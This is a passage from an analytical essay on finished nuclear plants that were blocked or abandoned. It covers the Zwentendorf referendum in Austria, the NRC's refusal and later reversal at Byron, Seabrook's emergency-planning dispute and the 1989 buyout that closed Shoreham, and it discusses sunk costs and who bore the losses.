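Meadows also describes the plant as "loaded with fuel," which is probably wrong. Early in 1978 the trade minister said in a written answer, published by the Austrian Parliament, that the fuel rods were ready to go into the reactor if required, that imports had begun on January 18 and that the last rods should arrive in March. GKT had to fly them in by helicopter because opponents had discovered its plans for a secret delivery. So the fuel was at the plant but not in the reactor, and without an operating permit GKT had no reason to load it later.

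A reactor that has never run keeps more of its salvage value, because its owner can resell the unused fuel and can sell or reuse the equipment without decontaminating it. Voters rejected Zwentendorf at the last point when this was still possible.

### Why people voted as they did

Stockinger, who campaigned against opening the plant, recalls "We can't waste all that money!" as the strongest argument for opening it. He may remember that argument best because it was the hardest to answer. In Bayer's summary of the campaign, supporters mainly stressed jobs and a secure, independent supply of electricity.

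Heinz Fischer, the SPÖ's leader in parliament, wanted to run the finished plant until the end of the century while Austria developed alternatives. This type of argument is sound once a plant exists. Some people who complained about wasting the plant may have meant the same thing, while others may have been committing the sunk-cost fallacy, and nobody knows how many were in each group.

Votes varied widely by region. In Vorarlberg 84.4 percent voted No, while 55.4 percent in Vienna and 59.8 percent in Burgenland, on the eastern border, voted Yes. Industrial centers tended to favor the plant and farming areas to oppose it, and support increased with distance from nuclear sites in Austria or abroad. Vorarlberg is a small state, but No won there by more votes than it did nationally, so the campaign there against a Swiss reactor helped decide the referendum.

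Party loyalty also mattered. The ÖVP told its supporters to follow their consciences, although Taus personally supported a No vote. Many people in districts where the party dominated did not vote, and Bayer concludes that the ÖVP's failure to call for a Yes was probably decisive. District results can't show why individuals acted as they did, but the plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had switched sides, so an ÖVP appeal for a Yes could easily have been enough.

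Shortly before the vote, Kreisky told reporters that he would not rule out resigning if the plant lost. The political scientist Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, argues that the campaign had indirectly become a contest between government and opposition, with the trade unions and employers' associations on the government's side. According to Meadows, Austrians still disagreed nine years later about whether Kreisky's statement had won the plant more votes from his admirers who disliked it than it had lost from his opponents who liked it. His party refused his offer to resign, and in May 1979 it won its best result since the war. The No was therefore not mainly a rejection of Kreisky, though the vote was so close that a small protest against him could have decided it.

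The closeness also limits what can be learned from the vote about sunk costs, since the result is compatible with both of the following cases. If the wish not to waste the money moved 5 percent of voters from No to Yes, a plant that existed only on paper would have lost by about 11 points. If it moved nobody, the unbuilt plant would have lost by one point.

### Six years on standby

After the vote, the owners challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court and kept about 200 people at the plant to protect it from corrosion so that it could still start. In 1980 the unions led a petition in favor of nuclear power that collected 421,282 signatures, against 147,016 for a rival petition. Neither changed the law, but the share of Austrians who wanted to open the plant rose from 30 percent in 1979 to 56 percent in 1985, according to polls that Bayer cites.

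On March 21, 1985, the SPÖ asked parliament to call a second referendum. Members voted 91 to 90 in favor, short of the two-thirds majority the motion needed. The ÖVP voted against it as a bloc. Bayer finds it plausible that the ÖVP's leaders expected the SPÖ to present an agreement as its own victory. That month, GKT decided to liquidate the plant. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and within days of learning how serious the accident was, leading politicians from both main parties declared Zwentendorf finished. Public support for opening it fell to 10 percent, according to Meadows.

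The owners had a reasonable case for keeping the forbidden plant ready for more than six years, although it looks like escalation of commitment. They were paying to keep open the option of running it. That option proved expensive and worthless, but by 1985 a majority of the public and half of the members voting in parliament were on their side.

A refusal is also easier to reverse while the project is still intact. Congress took eight months to overturn the committee's decision on the Tellico Dam. Austria's refusal lasted longer, partly because both main parties accepted in 1978 that only another referendum could reopen the question, and because the SPÖ agreed that calling one required more than a simple majority.

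### What the owners recovered and who paid

GKT tried to sell the plant's equipment as spare parts, and German reactors of the same design were the obvious customers. Sales were modest, and most of the equipment is still there. The owners had also considered converting the plant to burn gas, but the conversion would have cost too much. Many of the technicians moved to a new coal and gas plant nearby.

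The utility EVN, whose predecessor had owned about 11 percent of Zwentendorf, bought out the last of its partners in 2005. It opened a training center where nuclear workers could practice repairs inside a real reactor without radiation. EVN has also installed solar panels and rents the site to film crews and festivals. The income from these uses recovers very little of what the plant cost.

According to Meadows, the loss fell on the public budget because the electricity industry was largely publicly owned. Customers may have paid part of it through their bills. The construction cost came to about 1,000 schillings for each of the 5.1 million registered voters, or roughly 74 euros at the later exchange rate. The people who rejected the plant were therefore also paying for it, but the amount was too small to ruin anyone.

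By 1987, the American nuclear plants at Seabrook and Shoreham were, like Zwentendorf, finished and idle. Meadows had once believed that only Austria could abandon a completed nuclear plant, partly because in the United States the loss would fall on private investors.

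## Byron and Seabrook: how the US nuclear regulator treated finished plants

In January 1984 a US licensing board refused to let the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois operate. The refusal lasted nine months. At Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, neighboring Massachusetts held up the license by refusing to plan an evacuation. In 1987 the regulator changed its rules so that a plant could open without the state's help.

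By then the regulator was the NRC. A 1974 law had given it the AEC's licensing role but not the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power. According to the preface to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984), a board of three, chosen from a panel of lawyers, physicists, engineers, environmentalists and economists, held the hearing and ruled first. The losing side could take the case to an appeal board, and the commissioners could review the result if they chose. This arrangement resembles the remedy that Barton and colleagues tested, because the board that ruled on operation did not have to include anyone who had approved construction.

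### Byron: a refusal for lack of proof

Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago power company, was building two reactors at Byron, about 17 miles southwest of Rockford. TIME's *Nuclear Fissures* (1984) put the plant's cost at $3.4 billion and called the company the country's most experienced nuclear operator. The Rockford League of Women Voters and two environmental alliances opposed the license. The board heard eight disputed issues and decided all but one, quality assurance, for the company.

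A nuclear plant has far more welds, cables and pipes than government inspectors can check, so the NRC requires the builder to inspect its own safety-related work and keep records. At Byron the contractors employed the inspectors, and Commonwealth Edison audited the contractors. In 1982 an NRC team examined the plant because the agency had found serious problems at Zimmer, a reactor in Ohio. The team found no serious construction defects at Byron, but found that contractors had used poor methods to judge and certify their inspectors, so inspectors who reported no defects might not have been competent to find them.

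The following year a former inspector, John Hughes, came forward with allegations about Hatfield Electric, the electrical contractor. According to Commonwealth Edison (1984), the board reopened the hearing to find out, among other things, whether Hatfield had been giving inspectors the answers before they retook tests they had failed.

Commonwealth Edison had already begun to check the inspectors by repeating their work. The appeal decision that Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* describes the procedure. The company took a sample of the inspectors whose certification was in doubt, and properly certified inspectors rechecked the work each had examined in their first 90 days, where it was still accessible. An inspector passed if the recheck agreed with at least 95 percent of the original decisions on measurable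 features, such as dimensions, and at least 90 percent of those on welds judged by eye. If an inspector failed, the company checked another 90 days of that inspector's work. After a second failure, it checked all the inspector's remaining work and enlarged the sample by half.

The board ruled on January 13, 1984, when it had only a preliminary report on this program. It refused the license, saying that it had "no confidence" in the program, and found that Commonwealth Edison had failed to make sure its contractors did their quality assurance work. The deciding factor was that the company was not reinspecting all the work of Hatfield and of Hunter, the piping contractor, although it was doing so for the other contractors with weak programs. The board did not find that the plant was dangerous or that Commonwealth Edison could not run a reliable program. Its decision also overrode the NRC's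 own staff, who had recommended a license.

### The appeal and the reinspection results

Commonwealth Edison appealed on four grounds, including that the board had known the final results were imminent and should have waited for them. In May the appeal board agreed with that point but not with the company's claim that it had already earned a license. It held that the board had been right to withhold permission while there was real doubt about the inspectors, but wrong to deny the application outright before seeing the results. It sent the case back for another hearing, which took place in July and August.

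Every sampled inspector from Hatfield, Hunter and a third firm, Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, met the 95 percent standard, but five fell short on welds in their first three months. Four of the five had done no later inspections, so the company tested substitutes, who passed. The fifth, from Pittsburgh Testing, failed again. The company then checked the rest of his accessible work and tested all of his colleagues whose weld inspections it could still repeat, and those colleagues passed. Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed the plant, evaluated the discrepancies and found none that mattered to the design or to safety.

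On October 16, 1984, the same board reversed itself. The NRC issued a low-power license on October 31, before the appeal board had ruled on the opponents' challenge. The appeal board upheld the reversal on December 20, and the commissioners approved full power on February 12, 1985.

### Evidence or pressure?

There is a fairly strong case that new evidence changed the outcome. The board had refused because proof was missing, so more proof could legitimately change its decision. An NRC official told the commissioners that the program had involved a couple of hundred thousand reinspections, according to the NRC's *Discussion/Possible Vote on Full Power Operating License for Byron-1* (1985). The board had also publicly dismissed the program, so any wish to defend its earlier decision would have pushed it toward refusing again.

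But the evidence was weaker than the number of reinspections suggests. In *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal*, the opponents' lawyers, Cassel and Wright (1984), objected that contractors had reinspected their own work and that the second inspector could know what the first had decided. The second is a serious flaw, because the test was whether the two inspectors agreed, and people who know an earlier verdict are more likely to repeat it. Sargent & Lundy was also judging defects in a plant it had designed. Others had partly checked the firm's work. NRC inspectors had raised concerns about its designs, and Commonwealth Edison had hired another engineering company, Bechtel, to review about three systems. Neither review led to significant design changes.

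Two NRC officials also had doubts. In a proposed decision for the board, NRC staff (1984) reported that William Forney, a former resident inspector at Byron, thought a lack of serious defects did not necessarily show that the inspectors were competent. The builders might have done good work, or the design might have had so much margin that mistakes did not matter. Forney called this disagreement with his colleagues tiny, and a plant with good workmanship and wide margins is presumably safe to run. But the board had refused the license because it doubted the inspectors, and on Forney's view the program couldn't settle that doubt. D. W. Hayes, who headed the section responsible for Byron, had written in February 1984 that the program "tells us little" about the inspectors' capability. At the hearing he said he had meant only that it did not settle the question conclusively.

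The opponents also wanted to argue that the sample contained too many checks of paperwork, where errors could hardly hurt anyone, and too few of the work that mattered most for safety. The board excluded much of this testimony, partly because one expert's statement was late and partly because the program was meant to test inspectors rather than the plant. Yet the board then treated the results as reassuring about the plant. Cassel and Wright had reason to call this unfair, although the appeal board did not accept that it invalidated the license.

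There is little direct evidence of pressure. None of the company's four grounds of appeal was about money. In June 1984, shortly after the case went back to the board, the NRC's regional office assigned a manager to work solely on overseeing Byron. This could reflect either a push to get the plant licensed or a determination to examine it properly.

The money probably mattered indirectly, by giving the company reason to persist. When a board refuses a license for lack of proof, the applicant can return with more, and a company with $3.4 billion at stake will pay for almost any test that might help. Approval is much harder to reopen, and the opponents had far less money. This favors the owner of a finished plant even if every official ignores the investment. On balance, the reversal at Byron rested mainly on evidence, but nearly all of it came from the company that needed the license.

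### The record of refusals

Up to 2013, at least, the NRC had never finally refused to license a completed commercial reactor. In March of that year the commissioners upheld a licensing board's refusal for Calvert Cliffs 3, a reactor that had only been proposed, in Maryland. An advocacy group's statement published by Common Dreams (2013) called it the first time they had ever upheld the denial of a reactor license. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the obstacle was a breach of the Atomic Energy Act by the applicant, which was wholly owned by the French company Électricité de France. It listed a Louisiana facility as the only earlier denial, omitting Byron, perhaps because that refusal did not last.

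The count of zero covers only plants that reached a final decision, so it is weaker support for Justice Douglas's warning about momentum than it first appears. Patel, an editor at the trade magazine POWER, counted more than 100 canceled reactors among about 230 that the NRC and the AEC had examined. Nearly half of the canceled reactors were already under construction. If the other 130 or so all went into operation, more than a quarter of the reactors on which construction began in the United States were never finished or never ran. Owners who started building therefore had much more reason to fear losing their money than to fear a formal refusal.

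Many of these cancellations had nothing to do with safety. Patel lists falling demand forecasts, financing trouble, state approvals and competition from coal among the causes. In other cases safety and cost were hard to separate, and Zimmer is the best example.

### Zimmer: 97 percent complete

Cincinnati Gas & Electric and two partners proposed Zimmer in 1969 with a budget of $240 million. By January 1984 they had spent about $1.4 billion, according to TIME, and the plant had suffered from mismanagement and safety lapses. They did not expect to finish it before 1986, eleven years late. That month, about a week after the refusal at Byron, they announced that they would convert it to coal. Patel reports that the plant was then 97 percent complete and had cost $1.6 billion.

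The 97 percent figure is misleading in the same way as the 95 percent at Tellico. The owners still expected about two years of work, which they had to pay for before learning whether the NRC would license the plant. In the Tellico calculation, this means the remaining cost R was large, and the chance of refusal reduced the expected benefit B. The salvage value S was also unusually high for a nuclear plant, because a coal plant could use part of what the owners had built.

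A regulator can therefore stop a plant without denying it a license, by requiring proof or repairs that the owner decides not to pay for. This also spares officials from declaring a finished plant worthless. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because owners rarely give up for a single reason. The NRC's requirements raised costs at many plants, but so did high interest rates and bad management.

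Two other plants nearby failed in similar circumstances. The owners of Marble Hill in Indiana abandoned it half finished in the same month as Zimmer, after spending $2.5 billion. Workers there had routinely failed to repair air pockets in the concrete properly, and a task force had estimated the final cost at $7.7 billion or more. Consumers Power abandoned Midland in Michigan in 1986 after spending $4 billion. The NRC lists both as canceled plants that had construction permits, so neither counts as a refusal.

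TIME suggested that the Byron refusal had caused some of this anxiety and sped up investors' loss of faith in nuclear power. The board reversed the refusal within the year, so if TIME was right, the most lasting effects may have been on other companies' plants. But Marble Hill's owner had been short of cash for some time, and the partners at Zimmer are unlikely to have planned a conversion to coal in a week. The abstract of a trade article, *Midwest nukes tumble, rock industry*, reports that stock prices rose after the cancellations, the opposite of what we would expect if shareholders had wanted the plants finished.

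### Seabrook: a state refuses to plan

Seabrook's problem was emergency planning more than the quality of its construction. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a reactor in Pennsylvania, Congress and the NRC required a plant to have a plan for protecting the people around it before it could operate. Until then the NRC had paid little attention to emergency planning because it assumed safety equipment would make it unnecessary. Seabrook's owners had already received their construction permit when the requirement was introduced.

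The law Congress passed in 1980 offered two ways to comply. The preferred way was a state or local plan that met the NRC's sixteen standards. Without one, the NRC could still license a plant if a "State, local, or utility plan" gave reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public. The NRC's 1980 rules covered this second route only in general terms. They allowed exceptions if the gaps in a plan were insignificant, if the utility had compensated for them, or if there were "other compelling reasons" to let the plant run.

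Part of Seabrook's emergency zone lay in Massachusetts. According to *Testimony Presented by Governor Michael S. Dukakis Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Dukakis, 1987), about 50,000 Massachusetts residents lived in the zone, and on peak summer days the population rose to between 150,000 and 200,000. The beach roads were narrow and the traffic was notorious. Most houses near the shore were old wooden cottages that would give poor shelter from radiation. After what he called thousands of hours of review by his staff, Dukakis had concluded that nobody could evacuate the area in a serious accident, and he refused to take part in emergency planning.

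Dukakis's refusal gave Massachusetts something close to a veto over a plant in another state. As in cases of hold-up, the owners had already spent the money and now needed the cooperation of someone who had never agreed to the project. But this was not hold-up in the usual sense, because Dukakis was not asking for payment or better terms.

### The 1987 rule and the realism doctrine

In March 1987 the NRC proposed a new rule for plants in this position. The agency received about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters, and petitions with some 16,300 signatures. In August the House of Representatives voted 261 to 160 against an amendment that would have kept the rule from applying to two particular plants. The NRC adopted a revised version in October, when the rule affected only two pending applications, for Seabrook and for Shoreham on Long Island.

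At the center of the rule was what the NRC called the realism doctrine, which it had first set out in a 1986 decision on Shoreham. In its explanation of the rule, the NRC (1988) reasoned as follows:

1. State and local officials may refuse to plan for an accident, but if one happens they will do their best to protect people, as they always have in emergencies.
2. They will prefer a prepared response to an improvised one. If the utility's plan is the only plan that exists, they will generally follow it. A licensing board may presume this unless someone shows otherwise.
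3. The board therefore judges the utility's plan together with the help that officials would probably give. It applies the same sixteen standards as it would to a state plan, but makes allowances where a standard cannot be met without the government's cooperation and takes account of what the utility has done to compensate.
4. If the combination gives reasonable assurance that "adequate protective measures can and will be taken," the NRC may license the plant.

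The utility also had to show that it had made a sustained, good-faith effort to win the government's cooperation.

The first step is hard to dispute, and the state's lawyers barely contested it. The second is plausible, though officials who have never practiced a plan will probably carry it out badly. A state could overturn the presumption by offering an adequate plan of its own that it would actually use. But this option did little for a governor who believed that no adequate plan was possible, because producing one would also have given the utility the state plan it lacked.

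A greater weakness is that the doctrine addresses whether Massachusetts would respond to an accident, whereas Dukakis had argued that even its best efforts would fail because the roads could not carry the people. The rule left his objection to the third and fourth steps, which depend on what counts as adequate. The NRC required no particular evacuation time or reduction in radiation dose, only what was "reasonable and feasible" in the circumstances. A site that was hard to evacuate could therefore pass with a plan that did as well as the site allowed.

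In its 1986 decision, the NRC had said it might look favorably on a utility plan that could reduce radiation doses by about as much as a plan with government cooperation. The 1987 rule also meant that boards did not have to make this comparison. The NRC conceded that a utility plan was unlikely to protect people as well as one with full government cooperation, but maintained that such a plan could still be adequate.

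### Was the rule about the money?

The NRC wrote that its motive "is not economics." It said it was carrying out the compromise of 1980, when Congress had not wanted utilities "penalized" because a state failed to produce a plan. The NRC acknowledged that "penalized" might refer to costs, or simply to the unfairness of keeping a utility from running its plant because of the actions of outsiders it could not control.

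The denial is harder to accept because the rule's own summary states that Congress did not intend a lack of state participation to prevent the licensing of "substantially completed" plants. The realism doctrine does not depend on how complete a plant is, since officials would help people just as readily near a reactor whose construction had not begun in 1987. Completion matters if the concern is the money already spent, or the fairness of blocking a company after it has spent it. But the phrase may be only descriptive, because a plant that is ready for an operating license is normally almost finished.

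Dukakis had stronger evidence, a memorandum in which the NRC's general counsel defended the change. He quoted it in testimony in February 1987, shortly before the NRC published its proposal. According to Dukakis, the counsel wrote that "billions of dollars" had been invested and warned of "serious financial consequences." Dukakis told the commissioners that this was the only real justification anyone had offered. He said the owners had known about the evacuation problem when they applied for their construction permit, and that the NRC had promised both then and after Three Mile Island that the plant would not open until someone solved it. He compared the change to cutting the number of lifeboats on the Titanic because they took up space for paying passengers.

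Dukakis also doubted that the NRC would consider putting a new plant at Seabrook today. If he was right, the case fits the gap between the two thresholds described at the beginning, where a regulator would reject a project in advance but should accept it once it exists. A body that could weigh costs against safety could reasonably defend approval on those grounds. Dukakis also said that small power producers had offered the same amount of electricity for little more than half of what Seabrook's would cost. If Seabrook's figure included construction costs, as it presumably did, he was counting sunk costs against the plant, when he should have compared the offer with the cost of running it.

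But the NRC was not free to weigh the investment in this way. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, that the agency could not consider costs when it decided what adequate protection required. It could consider them only for safety measures beyond that level. After that, a rule that openly relied on the billions the owners had spent would have been easy to challenge in court. We would therefore expect the NRC to deny an economic motive in October whether or not it had one, so the denial is weak evidence that it had none.

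Massachusetts, New York and several other opponents challenged the rule, and in September 1988 another federal appeals court upheld it. In the opinion, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. United States* (1989), the judges found it reasonable to predict that officials would follow the only plan available. They accepted that the NRC might have changed its position since 1980, when it acknowledged that states could affect whether a plant operated, but they did not think such a change irrational. They observed that nothing in the rule's text encouraged the NRC to consider costs and that the agency had expressly denied that cost was its motive. They reviewed only the rule as written and left its use at a particular plant open to challenge.

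This is a sound reading of the text, but it resolves the question of motive little further than Justice Brennan did in 1961, when he declined to assume that the AEC would break the law. An agency can respond to an investment without explicitly weighing it, by choosing which problem to fix and when. The NRC said that it could have decided both applications case by case under its old rules, yet it wrote a new rule while two expensive plants stood idle because they lacked a state's cooperation. The investment very probably influenced that choice. That doesn't make the rule wrong, since there is a reasonable case against letting one state close a plant in another by declining to plan.

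### The license and the bankruptcy

The NRC gave Seabrook its full-power license in March 1990, and Massachusetts went back to court. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991), the court upheld the licensing board's decision to exclude expert testimony on the radiation doses people might receive in particular accidents, because the NRC judged emergency plans against general standards and such testimony could not show whether a plan met them. So the NRC never directly weighed the harm Dukakis feared, to people stuck in traffic during a release, when it decided on the license.

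The board had also authorized full power while four questions about the emergency plans were still open after an appeal. The court allowed this too, ruling that the board could treat the questions as too minor to delay the plant. At Byron, doubts about inspectors had been enough to withhold a license until the company resolved them. The NRC had a reason to treat the two cases differently, since it considered emergency planning less urgent than the soundness of the plant itself and already let operating reactors run for at least four months with deficient plans. The judges faulted only how the NRC had rejected a late complaint about an emergency exercise at the site. They told the agency to explain that rejection better but left the licenses in force.

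Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which had led the Seabrook project, filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, while the finished reactor stood idle and was not yet licensed. The plant had cost about $6.5 billion, and the company had also spent $800 million on a second reactor that it abandoned, according to Patel. Most of the shareholders' loss therefore came before the NRC's decision, but creditors and customers still stood to gain if the plant ran. Opponents pressed the NRC to examine whether the owners could afford to operate it safely. The agency normally exempted utilities from that inquiry and declined to make an exception. The court held that it had no power to review the refusal.

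## Shoreham: a licensed plant that New York State bought to close

The NRC's 1987 rule made it possible to license two idle plants, Seabrook and Shoreham. Seabrook went on to sell electricity, but Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, never did. The NRC licensed Shoreham and New York State bought it to close it, though people often remember it as a finished reactor that the regulator turned away. CNN Money's *Lilco agreement reached* (1997), a typical short account, says the plant never became operational because of concerns after Three Mile Island.

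The NRC licensed Shoreham for full power on April 21, 1989. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), had already run the reactor in tests at up to 5 percent of its capacity, but Suffolk County, where the plant stands, and New York State kept it from operating commercially. Seven weeks before the NRC issued the license, LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to a state authority for one dollar and never to run it.

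### From $65 million to $5.6 billion

Most of the figures below come from the New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996). The estimate for 1977 comes from News 12, a Long Island broadcaster that interviewed people from both sides of the dispute.

| Year | Stage | Expected completion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | LILCO proposes a nuclear plant | | $65–75 million |
| 1967 | LILCO chooses a 540-megawatt reactor | 1973 | $124 million |
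| 1969 | LILCO enlarges it to 820 megawatts | 1975 | $217 million |
| 1973 | The AEC issues the construction permit | 1977 | $560 million |
| 1977 | Construction continues | 1980 | Over $1 billion |
| 1985 | LILCO completes the plant and tests it | | $5.6 billion (final figure) |

LILCO enlarged the reactor because it expected demand to keep growing and a bigger unit to produce cheaper power. While the AEC was considering the application, The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* put the cost at $271 million. The AEC held about 70 hearings over three years and issued the permit on April 12, 1973. By then the estimate was at least seven times the original, which was already good reason to distrust LILCO's forecasts. The final cost was ten times the 1973 estimate.

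Estimates of Shoreham's total cost range from nearly $5.5 billion, according to the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), to at least $6 billion, according to News 12. About $2 billion of the $5.6 billion was interest and other financing costs. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* gives a cost of $4.2 billion at completion. The difference is probably mostly the cost of carrying the finished plant while it earned nothing.

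LILCO blamed inflation, interest rates and changing safety rules. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018) paraphrases the company's 1982 explanation. Contractors would not quote fixed prices while requirements kept changing. Workers had to tear out installed equipment, which disturbed other equipment, and parts arrived out of order. The containment building was finished early, so later additions had to go into a crowded space.

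State officials blamed LILCO. A 1984 audit found "gross mismanagement," and in December 1985 the Public Service Commission (PSC), which set electric rates in New York, ruled that the company's own mistakes caused $1.4 billion of the cost, a quarter of the total. LILCO's explanation could still account for much of the rest.

### Why LILCO kept going

Ross and Staw (1993) wrote a case study of LILCO, *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, because almost all research on escalation of commitment had concerned individuals rather than organizations. They examined the company's decisions over the 23 years between the plant's announcement and its abandonment.

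Staw had already sorted the causes of escalation into five classes: the economics of the project, the psychology of the people in charge, social pressure on them, the structure of the organization and forces outside it. *Project selection and termination*, an article for project managers, uses the same classes. The temporal model that Ross and Staw tested puts these causes in a rough order. A project begins because people expect it to be profitable. When results disappoint, managers defend their earlier choice and try to save face. If they continue for long enough, the organization and its allies come to depend on the project, which can keep it going after the managers have lost faith in it.

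Ross and Staw found support for the model at LILCO. The early decisions look like ordinary business judgments, since other utilities were also ordering large reactors to meet growing demand. By the end, LILCO depended on the plant, because writing it off without help would probably have bankrupted the company. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *LILCO* (1996), the company had $4 billion invested in Shoreham at the end of 1988. Its operations brought in only $235 million in cash, and it needed $575 million in the coming year for maturing debts and capital spending.

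The middle stage is harder to establish because it depends on what managers were thinking. In December 1988 a federal jury found that LILCO and a former president had lied to the PSC three times about Shoreham's schedule to obtain rate increases (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The trial judge later set the verdict aside. If the jury was right about the facts, the managers were deceiving the PSC more than themselves, and money is a simpler explanation than self-justification. LILCO also had a much better chance of charging customers for a working plant than for an abandoned one, so continuing may have served the company's interest at many points when it was a poor use of society's money.

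LILCO began the low-power tests in August 1985, when the county and state were already fighting the full license. Even a short run contaminates the fuel and equipment, so the tests destroyed salvage value that Zwentendorf's owners had kept. Company officials told the New York State Comptroller that they had thought a full license was probable and that delay would only add to the cost. But the main obstacle was evacuation, and running the reactor at 5 percent power could not show whether people could leave the area by road.

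Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who later chaired LIPA, considers the NRC's permission for the tests one of the great mistakes of the affair. The tests did make closure more expensive. Decommissioning cost $181.5 million, and disposing of the contaminated fuel cost another $115 million. But these costs together were about 5 percent of what LILCO had spent on the plant, so the tests did not much change the economics of the final decision.

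### The fight over evacuation

The NRC, not the county or state, had the authority to judge the reactor's safety. But the NRC required an emergency plan for the area within about 10 miles of the plant, and the county and state controlled the police and the roads. In February 1983, Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be safely evacuated. The county withdrew from planning, and the new governor, Mario Cuomo, ordered state officials not to approve any plan sponsored by LILCO.

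LILCO responded by assigning the emergency jobs to its own employees. The NRC also required an exercise to test the plan, but the county refused to take part. So the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) scheduled an exercise for February 13, 1986, with federal employees standing in for state and county officials. The county passed an ordinance that made it a crime to play those roles.

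In October 1984, President Reagan wrote to a Long Island congressman that his administration did not favor imposing federal authority over state and local objections to an emergency plan. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986), a memo by the White House lawyer who later became chief justice, argued that the letter did not prevent the government from suing the county, because the county was resisting any plan and any test of a plan rather than raising specific objections. That is a reasonable legal distinction, although the county, like Dukakis in Massachusetts, believed that no plan could work.

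For a while the county was also winning inside the NRC. In a letter in Roberts's file, Gregory Blass, the legislature's presiding officer, told FEMA that a state court had declared LILCO's plan unlawful and that the NRC's licensing and appeal boards had denied the company a license. But the realism doctrine soon let LILCO get past this obstacle. Federal officials tested LILCO's plan without the county and eventually approved it.

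The two sides were partly arguing about different evacuations. Kessel and other opponents asked how anyone could evacuate Long Island, where rush-hour traffic is bad and the bridges are at the western end. People east of Shoreham would have had to drive toward the plant to leave by road. Matthew Cordaro, the LILCO executive in charge of emergency planning, told News 12 that the company had studied the possible accidents and found that none would affect the population zone. He also said its plan could have taken care of the whole island.

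The NRC's rule required a plan only for the area near the plant, so LILCO could comply even if nobody could evacuate the whole island. But the opponents were right that many people outside the official zone might also have fled, and on an island with few exits they would have slowed down everyone else. In her book on Shoreham, summarized in *Nuclear power plant siting decisions* (2019), Joan Aron concludes that both the NRC and LILCO underestimated how thoroughly they needed to analyze evacuation and other safety issues.

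### Why the county and state could hold out

The county and state had not issued the construction permit, so they had no decision of their own to defend. They had not always opposed the plant. The county executive of the 1960s had called the plan a "stupendous installation," and Mike Dawidziak, a political strategist for the opponents, recalls that the county legislature once favored the plant by 16 to 2. By the end, 17 of the 18 members opposed it. Campaigners had gone door to door and run their own candidates, and newly elected members did not have to explain a change of mind.

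Shoreham's neighbors elected these officials but not the members of the NRC. The county and state could also cite events since 1973. In June 1979, about two months after Three Mile Island, some 15,000 people demonstrated at the plant and the police arrested 571. In September 1985, Hurricane Gloria left many customers without power for a week or more, and people asked how a company that couldn't restore power would handle a nuclear accident. The Chernobyl accident happened seven months later.

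Hurricane Gloria and Chernobyl probably hardened the opposition more than they created it. A 1984 Newsday poll, taken before either event, found that nearly two-thirds of respondents did not want Shoreham to operate. Kessel traces Cuomo's activism to Gloria, but by then Cuomo had been obstructing the evacuation plan for more than two years.

The county and state also had a financial reason to refuse, the opposite of what the usual account of sunk costs predicts. LILCO had spent billions on construction, but its customers had not yet paid for most of it. Patrick Halpin, a former county executive, says the company wanted the plant running so that it could begin recouping the cost. The 1986 law that created LIPA also stated that the rate increases needed to pay for construction would probably continue if the plant went into service. The construction cost was therefore sunk for society as a whole,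 but customers could still hope to avoid much of it if a refusal left LILCO's shareholders with the bill.

### The settlement of 1989

The legislature created LIPA in July 1986, with authority to close Shoreham and to take over LILCO if electric rates would be no higher as a result. In the spring of 1988, LIPA offered $8.75, then $10, then $12 for each LILCO share, and the company's board rejected all three offers. Cuomo and LILCO announced a deal that year to close the plant, but critics attacked it as too costly for customers. They announced a revised version on February 28, 1989. Its main terms, together with those of a related agreement on rates, were these:

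- LILCO would never operate Shoreham, even if the NRC licensed it, and would transfer the plant to LIPA for one dollar.
- LIPA would have the plant decommissioned, and LILCO would reimburse all of LIPA's costs of owning and dismantling it. LILCO could pass these on to its customers.
- The PSC would allow enough revenue to restore LILCO's credit to investment grade. Rates would rise by 5.4 percent in February 1989 and by 5 percent in both December 1989 and December 1990, with further increases possible during a ten-year recovery period.
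- The parties would arrange to resolve certain lawsuits against LILCO.

The PSC later granted increases of 4.15, 4.10 and 4 percent, and none in December 1994. Compounded, the six increases come to 31 percent.

An NRC license would have let LILCO run the plant, but only the PSC could decide how much of the plant's cost customers would pay. This helps explain why LILCO gave up a plant it was about to get permission to operate. It also explains much of the difference from Seabrook. Massachusetts did not regulate the rates of the New Hampshire company that led that project, and it could hardly buy a plant in another state. Once the NRC had found a way around Massachusetts's refusal to take part in emergency planning, the state had little left to bargain with. New York could still offer LILCO a financial rescue and threaten a takeover.

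Ross and Staw used the agreement to develop new theory about how escalation ends. At Shoreham, LILCO stopped when someone else took on most of the loss. Cordaro, who did not want the plant to close, says Cuomo had to offer a "sweetheart deal" to make the company give it up. Kessel defends the closure but thinks the shareholders should have paid more.

The federal government tried to slow the dismantling. In July 1989, Energy Secretary James Watkins wrote that his department would support an NRC order barring LILCO from taking steps toward decommissioning without permission. The NRC later insisted that LILCO follow procedures to keep protected systems from deteriorating. The NRC approved the transfer of the license to LIPA in February 1992 and the decommissioning plan that June. LIPA finished the work in 1994, on time and within budget.

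### Who paid

The main costs fell as follows, according to the New York State Comptroller.

| Who paid | What they paid |
|---|---|
| Customers | $4.2 billion of the construction cost, spread over 40 years, plus a return on the unpaid balance |
| Customers | About $965 million for decommissioning, closure and property |
| Shareholders | The $1.4 billion that the PSC had disallowed in 1985, less a tax deduction |
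| Federal taxpayers | Revenue lost through that deduction, which covered more than $780 million |
| State taxpayers | $15.3 million in advances that LIPA had not repaid by 1995 |

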